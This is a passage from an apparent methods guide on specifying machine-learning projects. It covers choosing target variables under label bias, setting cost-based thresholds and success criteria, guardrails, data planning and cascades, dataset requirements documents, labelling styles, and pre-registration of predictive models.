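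The objection is stronger as a description of how people actually evaluate these tools. The actuaries did judge them by cost. A validity check also tends to take the construct as given. If managers say they want to find heavy users of care, cost passes as a measure, and somebody else has to ask whether the programme should target heavy users. Jacobs and Wallach would raise that question under consequential validity, but many evaluators would leave it out. The sensible response is to insist that the team name the construct before anyone tests the measure, which doesn't require a new theory of validity.

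The prompts that Adebamowo and colleagues offer reviewers are useful whether or not one accepts the theory. One is to ask how each label came about, because a negative label may mean only that nobody tested the patient. They also describe how Pierson and colleagues exposed an inequality with a better target, by training a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported. The resulting measure of severity captured much more of the racial disparity in pain than radiologists' standard grades did.

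### When extra information makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that label bias, or systematic error in a recorded outcome, undermines the common rule of thumb of giving a model every available feature and relying on training to discount the useless ones.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. Yet adding neighbourhood as a feature makes a model better at predicting arrests, and the model will then give that person the higher score. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, the feature also makes the model worse at predicting crime.

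Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $X$ the features already in the model and $Z$ the feature in doubt. When the prediction is linear in $Z$, leaving $Z$ out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome if

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)]$$

have opposite signs. In words, among people who are alike in other respects, the feature goes with more of the proxy but less of the real thing, or the reverse. A team can estimate the relation to the proxy from its data. It usually can't estimate the relation to the true outcome, because nobody recorded that, so it has to argue from what it knows about policing or medicine. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 real felony cases, they had to simulate the later offending. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the rule of thumb holds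 and more information helps.

### Three tests for candidate targets

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a test for whether a model has learned to predict the wrong thing. The team names one or more outcomes that are acceptable for the model to predict and one that is unacceptable, such as race. It rescales the model's scores to fit each outcome separately, measures the error for every person on every outcome, and tests whether the errors are larger for the unacceptable one. If they aren't, the team has not established discriminant validity.

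Coston tried this on a model that uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students will earn above-median first-year grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of students. A version that Coston trained to conceal race also failed.

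The result for race needs careful interpretation because 93 per cent of the students in the data were white. Coston's test uses logarithmic loss, where lower is better. Without any information about individual students, giving each one a 93 per cent chance of being white scores about 0.25, while giving each one a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades scores 0.69. Rescaling the scores doesn't remove the advantage that race has as a target.

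Another of Coston's figures doesn't depend on how common each group is, and it does support the finding for the original model. The model gave a randomly chosen white student a higher score than a randomly chosen non-white student 89 per cent of the time, but ranked a student with above-median first-year grades over one with lower grades only 63 per cent of the time. The lopsided data alone could explain the failure of the version that Coston trained to conceal race.

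Coston stresses that passing such a test does not prove a model valid and that failing may only mean there were too few data. Testing the scores against race might also have missed the problem with using cost as the target, because the average scores in Obermeyer's sample were nearly the same for Black patients (52nd percentile) and White patients (50th). Black patients were sicker, so their scores should have been higher.

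AEquity compares candidate labels directly and needs little data. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, start from the idea that a good label should pick out similar patients in each group. They train a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and use its learning curve to estimate how many examples it needs for each group. They tried the method on 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of a set of insurance claims, with the same three targets that Obermeyer and colleagues compared. With total cost as the label, high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, which means the network needed roughly 40 per cent more examples for one group than for the other. With active chronic conditions as the label, they could not distinguish the difference from zero.

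This check is an easy way to spot that a label may mean different things for different groups, but it can't show that the label means the right thing for either group. A label unrelated to health, such as being born on an even date, might pass, and a good label might fail if the two groups tend to have different illnesses.

Sometimes several targets are defensible, and the team needs to know how much depends on the choice. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call this multi-target multiplicity. Using a public, partly synthetic version of Obermeyer's data, they trained one model for each of the three targets, put the predictions on a common scale and combined them:

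$$\hat{y}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\alpha_k\,\hat{y}^{(k)}(x),\qquad \alpha_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{3}\alpha_k=1.$$

Here $\hat{y}^{(k)}$ is the prediction for target $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. Some agencies already combine predictions like this. A tool for allocating housing in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adds up a homeless person's predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits within a year.

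Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that, for nearly 5 per cent of patients, some weights would lead to selection and others to rejection. When they kept a single target and switched between models of almost equal accuracy, the decision changed for only about 1 to 2 per cent of patients. Yet when Black and colleagues surveyed work on fairness in machine learning, they found that most of it concerned statistical modelling and little of it examined how people formulate the problem.

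If the hospital takes the top 10 per cent of patients, more than half of the places go to the same people whatever the weights are. The hospital can defend selecting those people without settling the argument about targets. A patient who misses out only under certain weights is entitled to ask why the hospital chose those weights.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also looked for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found them to be 95 per cent for chronic conditions and 5 per cent for total cost. Selecting the most Black patients may be a reasonable goal for a hospital, but it differs from measuring need as well as possible, and the hospital should say which it is pursuing. The method also assumes that every candidate target is reasonable. A hospital that compared three measures of spending might find little disagreement between them and still misjudge need.

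### A checklist for comparing candidate targets

A team can work through these steps with existing records and a few simple models:

1. Describe the construct in one sentence without mentioning any column in the database. If two people on the team would write different sentences, settle that before going on.
2. List several candidate targets, and include at least one from a different source. Billing records and medical records make a better pair than two kinds of bill.
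3. For each candidate, trace how a value gets into the records. Find out who had to visit, test, refer, arrest or approve someone first, and whether a blank or a zero could mean that nobody looked.
4. Write down what else could raise or lower the value while the construct stays the same, and which groups that would affect.
5. Find a second measure of the construct, if only for a few hundred people. Compare groups at the same level of that measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared the costs of equally ill patients.
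6. Train a simple model on each candidate and test every model against every candidate, as well as against the second measure. Check that people with the same score look alike on the second measure whatever group they belong to.
7. Apply the real cut-off and look at who is selected under each target. Count the people whose outcome depends on the choice, and read some of their files.
8. Look for features that affect how the target gets recorded, such as neighbourhood for arrests. Train the model with and without them, and write down the assumption behind keeping or dropping each one.
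9. Record which target won, why, whom it is likely to undercount, and what evidence would change the decision.
10. If every candidate fails the comparison in step 5, collect a better label or don't build the model.

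## Setting success measures and thresholds

After choosing a target variable, a team must still decide how well a model must predict it and what should improve in the organisation as a result. CRISP-ML(Q), the version of CRISP-DM for machine learning, adds quality checks at every stage. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) recommends success criteria at three levels. Its example is a factory that wants a model to replace a manual quality check that has a failure rate of 3 per cent.

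| Level | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Business | Failure rate below 3 per cent |
| Machine learning | Accuracy above 97 per cent |
| Economic | Cost saved per part by automating the check |

The economic line gives a measure but no value, so the factory would have to add one, such as four cents a part. Translating the first line into the second also requires a choice. "Failure rate" could mean the share of all parts that inspectors misjudge, the share of defective parts they miss, or the share of shipped parts that customers send back. Only the share of all parts misjudged translates into "accuracy above 97 per cent".

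### A model that never raises an alarm

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 parts are defective. A model that passes everything misjudges only those 100, so it scores 99 per cent accuracy and meets the criterion. Google uses the same arithmetic in its machine-learning course to warn developers about rare events. Here is that model beside an invented one that does some inspecting:

| Per 10,000 parts | Passes everything | Raises alarms |
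|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 100 | 0 | 90 |
| False alarms | 0 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 510 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.9% |

The useless model meets the criterion that the useful one fails. Studer and colleagues mention that data scientists might also improve the true-positive rate (also known as recall or sensitivity), which is the share of defective parts that the model catches. They treat this as optional, but the factory should include the true-positive rate in the criterion.

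Medicine has the same problem with rare conditions. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* (2026) cites a study of prenatal screening for trisomies, in which a fetus has an extra chromosome. Standard screening achieved high accuracy despite poor sensitivity because most of the pregnancies were unaffected. Its AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random affected case above a random unaffected one, was also high.

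### What each mistake costs

The factory can choose between the two models by putting a cost on each kind of mistake. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, for a second look by an inspector, and a missed defect costs 9. If $p$ is the probability that a part is defective, raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)\times 1$ and letting the part through has an expected cost of $p\times 9$. The alarm is cheaper when

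$$p>\frac{1}{1+9}=0.1.$$

So the model should flag a part with a 15 per cent chance of being defective, even though the part is probably fine. At these costs, the total per 10,000 parts is 900 if every part is passed and 590 with the model that raises alarms.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for cases where correct decisions have costs too:

$$p^*=\frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}.$$

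$C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $C_{FN}$ of a missed case, $C_{TN}$ of correctly raising no alarm, and $C_{TP}$ of correctly raising one. Regardless of these costs, software often uses a probability threshold of 0.5, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. The scikit-learn documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is probably not the best choice for a given task.

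The harm from each kind of error doesn't have to be measured in money, and people who can't say how many times worse one error is than another can often answer a more practical question. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore a 10 per cent risk of cancer, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold also depends on how well the action works. In another of their examples, a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks but gives 1 per cent of patients an equally harmful side effect, so it is worth giving to people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10 per cent. If it prevented a fifth, the threshold would be 5 per cent.

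Elkan warns that people can easily measure different costs from different baselines. In one credit dataset, lending to a bad customer costs 5, refusing a good one costs 1 and correct decisions cost nothing. But a bank that refuses a loan neither gains nor loses money, whether or not the customer would have repaid, while a good loan earns it 1 and a bad loan loses it 5. If the bank lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, it loses 4. If it lends to four good customers, it gains 4. The difference is 8, but the dataset's costs give a difference of 6. In this case the error doesn't change the cut-off, since the bank should still refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of defaulting. But it would make an estimate of the model's savings wrong, and the economic criterion depends on that estimate.

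A cost-based cut-off also requires accurate probabilities. Dividing every prediction by ten would not change how the model ranks patients, so its AUC would stay the same. But as Vickers and colleagues point out, a patient with a 40 per cent risk would hear that it was 4 per cent and go without a biopsy. The organisation must also be able to act on every case the model flags. The recruiter with 40 interview slots can't invite more than 40 people, however many clear the cut-off.

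*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a 2026 study of prostate patients, shows the effect of moving a threshold. Compared with a fixed cut-off for PSA density (a blood-test result adjusted for prostate size), the model avoided 44 biopsies at a 25 per cent threshold and missed no additional significant cancers. At 30 per cent it avoided 65 biopsies but missed six more cancers, so six of the 21 extra patients who avoided a biopsy had cancer. A patient who is already very ill might accept those odds even if a younger one would not.

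### How many parts the factory must test

Suppose the factory has a model whose true failure rate is 2 per cent. To show that this beats 3 per cent, it must test enough parts to rule out luck. It wants at most a 5 per cent chance of approving a model that is no better than the inspectors (the significance level), and an 80 per cent chance of approving one that really achieves 2 per cent (the power). The US standards institute's statistics handbook has a formula for this, in NIST's *Sample sizes required*:

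$$N\ge\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.03\times0.97}+0.842\sqrt{0.02\times0.98}}{0.03-0.02}\right)^2\approx 1{,}588.$$

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve for 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. The handbook describes a small correction that adds 100 parts. Without that correction, the model meets the criterion if it fails on 36 or fewer of the 1,588 parts, or about 2.3 per cent. A failure rate of 2.5 per cent would look like an improvement but wouldn't meet the criterion.

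The number of test parts needed rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller. Testing a model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent takes only about 330 parts, but testing one with a rate of 2.5 per cent takes about 6,800. The definition of failure can affect the number even more. If the factory wants to miss fewer than 3 per cent of defective parts, all 1,588 test parts have to be defective. If one part in a hundred is defective, the factory would have to inspect nearly 160,000 parts to find that many.

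The formula also assumes that the inspectors' 3 per cent is exact. If it is a rough estimate, the factory should have the inspectors and the model judge the same parts.

Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives a quick rule for failures that should almost never happen. If 300 tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

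### Something to beat

The inspectors' 3 per cent is a baseline, the result the model has to beat. A model can beat the inspectors and still do worse than a cheaper method, so the factory should also test a simple rule, such as rejecting any part of the wrong weight. Zinkevich estimates that if machine learning would give a product a 100 per cent boost, a rule of thumb will give it half of that.

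Vickers and colleagues always compare a model with treating everyone and treating no one, because both are often reasonable policies. They use a measure called net benefit, which credits a model for each case it catches and charges it for each false alarm, at a rate that depends on the threshold. If a model catches $T$ cases and raises $F$ false alarms among $N$ people or parts, its net benefit is

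$$\frac{1}{N}\left(T-\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,F\right).$$

For the factory's second model, this is $(90-500/9)/10{,}000\approx 0.0034$, which is as good as catching 34 defects per 10,000 parts with no false alarms. Passing every part scores zero, and flagging every part scores about −0.1.

A baseline estimated from memory can make a new system look better than it is. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a pilot at a global bank, where staff estimated that rewriting a procedure by hand took 27.4 hours on average and that polishing an AI draft took 2.9. The estimates for manual work clustered at 17, 25 and 33 hours, so they were probably rough guesses. Nobody graded the drafts for accuracy, and a quick draft that omits a regulatory step could cost the bank more than it saves.

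### Targets and floors

Ali and colleagues set two thresholds for each important measure, a floor and a target. The floor depends on how much harm a failure would do and what safeguards already exist. The bank rejects the system if it falls below the floor, and can expand its use without extra controls if it reaches the target. If the system falls between the two, the bank can release it with closer review or for limited purposes, and set a date for reaching the target. The business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on both thresholds before they see any results. Ali and colleagues compare the pessimistic end of the measure's confidence interval with the thresholds.

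Google recommends ambitious success measures and accepts that some results will count as neither success nor failure. This is good advice for a target, but an ambitious floor is more likely to lead a team to reject a useful system, which Kozyrkov warned about. In the factory, the floor might be the inspectors' 3 per cent and the target 1.5 per cent. If a model misses the criteria, Studer and colleagues recommend that the team return to an earlier phase or stop the project. They did not design their process for safety-critical systems, which may need stricter checks.

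Writing the numbers down can also expose mistakes. The bank had set a floor of at most 50 per cent irrelevant sentences and a target of at most 55 per cent, so the target was easier to meet than the floor. In another project, the model was originally going to grade its own hallucinations.

### Guardrails

A model can reach its target by making something else worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify uses guardrails to prevent this when it tests changes on some of its users. In the paper's example, a change should increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are the guardrail because the extra music might replace podcasts. The team decides in advance how large a fall in podcast minutes it could tolerate, and the change passes only if the data rule out a larger fall.

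Under Spotify's rule, a change fails if the test is too noisy to rule out a harmful fall. Passing any change that shows no statistically significant fall would be easier, but it would reward teams for testing badly, because small, noisy tests rarely find a significant fall. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes guardrails based on expected loss, which also block noisy experiments more often.

Small organisations may be unable to satisfy such a rule. Suppose 10 per cent of the hiring company's new staff resign within a year, and the company wants to show that the model hasn't raised this to 12 per cent. It would need about 1,550 new hires by the handbook's formula. A company that hires 20 people a year could instead treat a rise in resignations as a reason to investigate.

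A team must also decide what happens when a model breaches a guardrail. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at large technology companies, argues that every measure needs a clear role in the decision. Some measures only help developers find faults, while a rare but damaging failure may block a release even if average quality improves. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a method for testing systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, marks each measure as "observe", "review" or "block". Some failures, such as exposing personal data, always block release, even if someone has marked the measure "observe" by mistake.

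*AgentX* (2026) is more lenient. In its system, AI agents run experiments on a recommender, and a breach leads to human review. A change with a large benefit can go ahead despite a moderate breach. This saves some good changes, but the reviewers need to know beforehand how large a gain justifies how large a breach. Otherwise they are in the same position as Kozyrkov's team, which began to doubt its minimum once it had something to launch.

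### A minimum for each group

Suppose a medical screening model has an error rate of 1.5 per cent for nine-tenths of patients and 12 per cent for the rest. Its overall error rate is 2.55 per cent, so it meets a 3 per cent limit despite performing badly for one group of patients. Studer and colleagues recommend breaking results down to find such weaknesses. If the success criteria also state a minimum level of performance for each group, the model must meet it for every group before release.

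Each group then needs its own test data. To show that a true error rate of 2 per cent is below 3 per cent in four groups, the team needs 1,588 people from each. A model with that error rate has an 80 per cent chance of passing in each group, but only a 41 per cent chance of passing in all four, because $0.8^4\approx0.41$. Schultzberg and colleagues show that when a change must pass every guardrail test, the team need not change the significance level but has to increase the power. If the team divides the 20 per cent risk of wrongly rejecting the model equally between the four groups, it needs about 2,610 people from each. If a group is too small for that, the team should record that it doesn't know how well the model works for those people, and decide whether to use it on them.

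### One measure or several

The best model depends on the measure used, so Google advises teams to agree on one measure to optimise and set "acceptability goals" for the rest. A bank looking for fraud, for instance, might maximise recall while keeping precision (the share of alarms that are correct) above a fixed level.

A team can also combine its measures into one score. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that this removes contradictory results. But they say that finding a good formula takes long research and broad agreement, that one formula may not suit all parts of a large company, and that staff can struggle to understand a complicated score.

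Ready-made scores come with weights that the team may never have thought about. The F1 score, for example, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) compares tests for a cancer that 20 per cent of patients have. One test catches 60 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of the other patients. A second catches 99 per cent and clears 47 per cent. The first has the better F1 score, at 60 per cent against 48. But for every 10,000 patients, the second finds 780 more cancers and leads to 4,220 more biopsies. That is between five and six extra biopsies per extra cancer found, and doctors would accept ten, which corresponds to a threshold of 10 per cent. At that threshold, the test with the better F1 score has the same net benefit as giving everyone a biopsy. Versions of the score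 that give recall more weight don't solve this, because the right weight changes with how common the disease is.

Even carefully chosen weights can determine which model wins. In the bank's pilot, Ali and colleagues compared two models for drafting credit memos on six measures. With equal weights, Llama 4 beat Gemini 2.5 by 2.59 to 2.45. They report that putting extra weight on citations and unsupported statements reversed the order, with Gemini ahead by 2.62 to 2.37. However, the weights they give add up to 1.15, and applying them to the published results produces a near tie. Reducing the four smaller weights so that the total is 1 puts Gemini ahead by 2.38 to 2.31, which still supports their point, though the example is weaker than the reported scores suggest.

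They use a combined score only to rank models, and require a system to pass every gated measure before the bank relies on it, since good citations can't make up for invented figures. But each extra requirement adds another chance of rejecting a good system by accident. A system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60 per cent chance of passing them all. Ali and colleagues would therefore set floors only for measures connected to a serious harm. For most teams, the best arrangement seems to be to use floors to decide which models are acceptable and a single score to choose among them.

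### When a team needn't agonise over the objective

Zinkevich is relaxed about the first training objective but strict about measurement. He recommends setting up metrics early because users give permission more readily then, and because the team will have past data if a concern comes up later. The team also learns which metrics its changes affect. For example, a team that wants more daily users may find that even drastic changes to the product hardly affect that number.

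He would use effects slower than clicks, such as whether the user came back the next day, in launch decisions but not in the first objective. When colleagues complain about something the objective ignores, such as the number of joke apps in search results, he wants them to have people count it. In one of his examples, an engineer's new feature increases app installations but daily users fall by 5 per cent, so the team decides not to launch it. If this happens repeatedly, he says, the objective may need revising.

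Zinkevich's reason for not agonising, that most measures rise together early on, applies only to the first two of his three project phases. In the third, gains shrink and some measures fall as others rise. He imagines one system with a million daily users and $4 million in daily revenue, and another with two million users and $2 million. A team running either would probably refuse to switch to the other. No fixed weighting of users and revenue could justify both refusals unless it scored the systems exactly equal. Zinkevich defends the refusals because predictions about such changes may be wrong and each measure protects against a different risk. A pair of guardrails, one on each measure, would lead to the same refusals, but they would also favour whichever system the team happened to build first.

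The advice therefore suits a young product that already records plenty of user behaviour and whose mistakes are quick to find and undo, as they are on most websites. Even then, the team can still miss harms that it doesn't measure. The advice is much less suitable for a hospital that pays doctors to label X-rays, because changing the target variable could mean paying them to label the images again.

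## Planning the data and fixing the plan in writing

Once a team has settled the decision, the target variable and the success criteria, it can work out what data it needs. A hypothetical lender, for example, wants a model to help choose which first-time applicants get a two-year online loan. It has decided to predict whether a borrower will fall three monthly payments behind within a year of receiving the money.

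The population is therefore everyone who applies online for a first loan. The lender may have far more records of returning customers, but many of them have already repaid a loan, so including them could make the model underestimate the risk of lending to first-time applicants. The unit, meaning what each row of data represents, should be an application, because the lender accepts or rejects applications. Some people apply more than once. If the same person's applications end up in both the training and test data, the model can do well in testing by recognising people from the training data.

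The features have to be limited to information available when the borrower applies, because that is all the lender will have when it uses the model. The lender can label a loan only after a full year, since a loan that began two months ago can't be three payments behind and would look good whoever had taken it. The lender also needs a rule for labelling borrowers who agree a payment holiday. A sample-size calculation then gives the number of applications that the success criteria require.

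### Outcomes that past decisions have hidden

The lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Suppose staff phone all 200 applicants with irregular incomes, accept the 40 who seem most reliable, and keep no record of the calls.

| Irregular earners | Applicants | Would default | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Rejected | 160 | 56 (nobody knows this) | 35% |
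| All | 200 | 58 | 29% |

A model trained and tested on the accepted borrowers would predict a 5 per cent default rate for irregular earners. If the lender then dropped the calls and relied on the model, it might accept all 200.

The lender can tell from its records only that between 2 and 162 of the 200 would default (1 to 81 per cent). It could assume that rejected applicants behave like accepted ones with the same recorded details, but that assumption is false because of the phone calls. It could find out how the rejected applicants handled loans from other lenders, but anyone who got a loan from another lender had passed that lender's checks.

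A more reliable method is for the lender to accept a random sample of the people it would normally reject. If it did this with 50 of the 160, it could narrow the range for all 200 to roughly 18 to 40 per cent. If a bad loan loses five times what a good one earns, as in Elkan's credit example, the experiment would cost about as much as 55 good loans earn. The lender can't go back and make those loans later, so it has to decide on the experiment while planning the data. Where random acceptance would be too dangerous, as with releasing defendants from jail, the specification can restrict the model to the kinds of people whose outcomes are on record.

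Sometimes the label is a past decision. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) quotes a developer in India who worked with insurers' past decisions to accept or deny claims. The developer thought 10 to 15 per cent of those decisions were wrong and saw no way to correct them.

Another team in India predicted where poachers would strike. When patrollers disputed the predicted locations, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. If the patrols had followed the model, they might have concentrated in a few places and driven the poachers elsewhere.

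### Data cascades

Sambasivan and colleagues call such problems data cascades, meaning faults in data that build up and do damage later in a project. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people who were applying AI where mistakes could endanger people or other living things, in fields such as cancer detection, lending and landslide monitoring. Twenty-three were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa. Of the interviewees, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 per cent two or more in a single project.

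| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messy physical surroundings | 54.7% | Weather shifts a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | Developers don't realise that most poaching attacks are missing |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
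| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators change a data format, and a robotics team loses four months of data |

Cascades from physical surroundings took longest to appear, sometimes two or three years. Developers often trained models on clean data, so specks of dust on an image could make a model for detecting eye disease fail, and a drop of oil could be misclassified as cancer.

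These percentages don't measure how common cascades are in AI generally, because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, asked specifically about data quality, and relied on what people remembered. The regional figures are suggestive but even less certain, because the groups were very small. Eight of the 14 interviewees in Africa described conflicting incentives, compared with two of the 16 in the United States.

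The interviews are better evidence of how projects go wrong. Sambasivan and colleagues believe that teams could avoid most cascades by acting early, which seems right for some of their examples. A data plan could have required the GPS app to record every five minutes and someone to check it in the first week. One American team working at sea in the Nordic region wrote its plan in advance and kept such full notes that a record of someone's lunch break later saved a large part of its data. When writing its plan, a team is less likely to foresee every way a camera might move, so it also has to budget for checking data after release.

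Plans also fail when the people who collect the data have no reason to follow them. In one Indian health project, doctors had little patience for long tests, and 25 to 30 per cent of the recordings were under ten minutes, too short to analyse. The team had to explain why length mattered. A community health worker told a start-up founder that she earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she collected good data. A data plan should cover training and pay as well as file formats.

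Teams now also use data that no field worker collected. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), another interview study, extends the concern to synthetic data, to labels that one model produces for another, and to models that judge other models' work. Earlier research has shown that such judges have their own biases, and that models get worse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output. If the lender has a language model read applicants' bank statements and label their incomes as regular or irregular, its plan should specify the model and how many statements a person will check.

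### Writing requirements before building a dataset

Software engineers commonly write down what a program must do before deciding how to build it. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset builders do the same, and proposes five documents, each with a named owner. The right-hand column below applies them to the lender.

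| Document | What it settles | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | What data the project needs, and why | Show how all kinds of first-time applicant repay, including irregular earners |
| Design document | How to get the data, and whether existing data would do | Use old loans, plus 50 random loans to people staff would reject |
| Implementation diary | What happened during collection, and why | Stopped random loans for two weeks in August because funds ran short |
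| Testing report | Whether the data meet the requirements and are safe to use | Only 38 of the 50 random loans have a full year of payments |
| Maintenance plan | Who fixes errors and notices when the data go stale | Credit manager compares new applicants with old ones every quarter |

Hutchinson and colleagues insist on separating requirements from design. In their programming analogy, it is a requirement that a function return a sorted list, but the choice of sorting method is a design decision. For the lender, learning how irregular earners repay is a requirement, and random lending is one way to meet it. If the lender wrote only "use last year's loans", readers couldn't tell what those loans were supposed to show.

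Their template for the requirements specification also has spaces for unintended uses of the data, the people the team consulted, and how it resolved their conflicting needs. It ends with signatures and a log of changes. For one of its simplest items, the team writes two or three made-up examples of what the data should look like. A team that writes three imaginary loan applications may quickly discover that its members disagree about whether income should be monthly or annual.

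The testing report compares the finished data with the requirements. Ideally each requirement gets a pass or a fail, and if nobody can say which, the requirement was probably too vague. The team also lists the requirements it hasn't tested and explains why. A tester looks for ways the data could do harm, such as by exposing someone's identity.

Hutchinson and colleagues expect resistance, because teams like to start collecting data straight away and the people they consult may be reluctant to commit to anything in writing. Some teams will also adjust the requirements to suit a dataset they already have. This is hard to prevent because reusing old data is often sensible, and Hutchinson and colleagues themselves see little reason to build a new dataset if an existing one is good enough. A team can tell whether reuse is justified by writing the requirements first and then testing the old data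 against them.

Hutchinson and colleagues base their proposal on a detailed comparison with software engineering, and do not test whether writing these documents leads to better data. They expect dataset development to be cyclical, with new requirements starting another cycle. Five documents would be a lot for a small team, which could put the same information on a few pages.

### Three styles of labelling

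Even a thorough requirements document can leave a label's meaning unclear. Suppose the hiring company asks its managers to listen to 1,000 recorded sales calls and label each good or poor. They may disagree about a call in which a salesperson politely advises a customer not to buy.

In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), Muller and colleagues used interviews with 15 data scientists to study teams whose labels depend on expert knowledge. They identified three styles of labelling, which Guerdan and colleagues summarise. Teams with a principled style write their guidelines before labelling starts. Teams with an iterative style start labelling and refine the guidelines as they go. Teams with an improvisational style keep labelling open-ended and work out what they want from the labels while making them. The interviews are enough to show that these styles exist, but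 not which one produces the best labels.

A principled style is closest to specifying first, but the managers may not think of the polite refusal until they hear one. An iterative style would let them label 50 calls, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the guide, but a label's meaning could change partway through. If they decide at call 600 that a polite refusal can be good, the first 600 labels follow one rule and the last 400 another. They would need to recheck the early calls, or at least those in which the customer didn't buy. Improvising is reasonable for a small batch that the company will throw away, but much riskier for test data, because the company would be measuring its model against a standard that changed during labeling.

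Managers may also keep disagreeing after reading the same guide. The company should keep each manager's label as well as the majority label, because a call that splits the managers evenly is different from one they all agree on.

### Two results from the same posts

A team with good data and consistent labels can still choose the version of its problem that makes the model look best. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe earlier work on predicting how many times people will repost a message on social media. If researchers ask whether a post will get at least ten reposts, a model can achieve an accuracy close to 100 per cent. If they ask how many reposts it will get, and keep every post in the data, the model achieves an $R^2$ of about 35 per cent. This measure is

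$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the number of reposts that post $i$ received, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average for all posts. At 35 per cent, the model's total squared error is about a third smaller than if it had predicted the average every time.

Both results are correct. The first sounds better because very few posts reach ten reposts, so a model that always answered "no" would score almost as well, like the factory model that never raises an alarm. Someone who tried both versions could publish the first as a success and omit the second.

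A team can switch to an easier target variable without misusing the test data, because it can make the switch earlier, while comparing models. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists who sometimes replaced a target variable that was too hard to predict. There can be good reasons for this, but a reader who sees only the final target can't tell how many others the team tried.

### Pre-registration in two phases

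Pre-registering a study means recording a time-stamped plan before carrying it out. The practice is common in psychology, medicine and economics, where researchers used to have more freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Hofman and colleagues adapt pre-registration to prediction.

Their protocol assumes three sets of data. A team trains its models on the first, compares them on the second (the validation data), and uses the third (the test data) once, at the end. The team fills in a form at two points.

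| When | What the team declares |
|---|---|
| Phase A, before any training | The research question; the outcome and how it is measured; the features; how the team will form the training and test data; any filtering or transformation; the performance measures, with any cut-offs; the baselines |
| Phase B, after choosing a model but before opening the test data | The prediction method; the training details, such as settings, random seeds and computing budget; whether anyone has already seen the test data; any further analyses; any changes to the answers in phase A |

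Before phase A, researchers may explore each column of data separately to look for missing values, coding errors and unusual ranges. They must not examine how features relate to the outcome, even by calculating a simple correlation, because that could influence which outcome they choose. Between the two phases, they can try as many models as they like on the training and validation data. They can also change their plan if they report the change in phase B. In the sample form, for a project predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the researcher reports dropping sex and age from the features.

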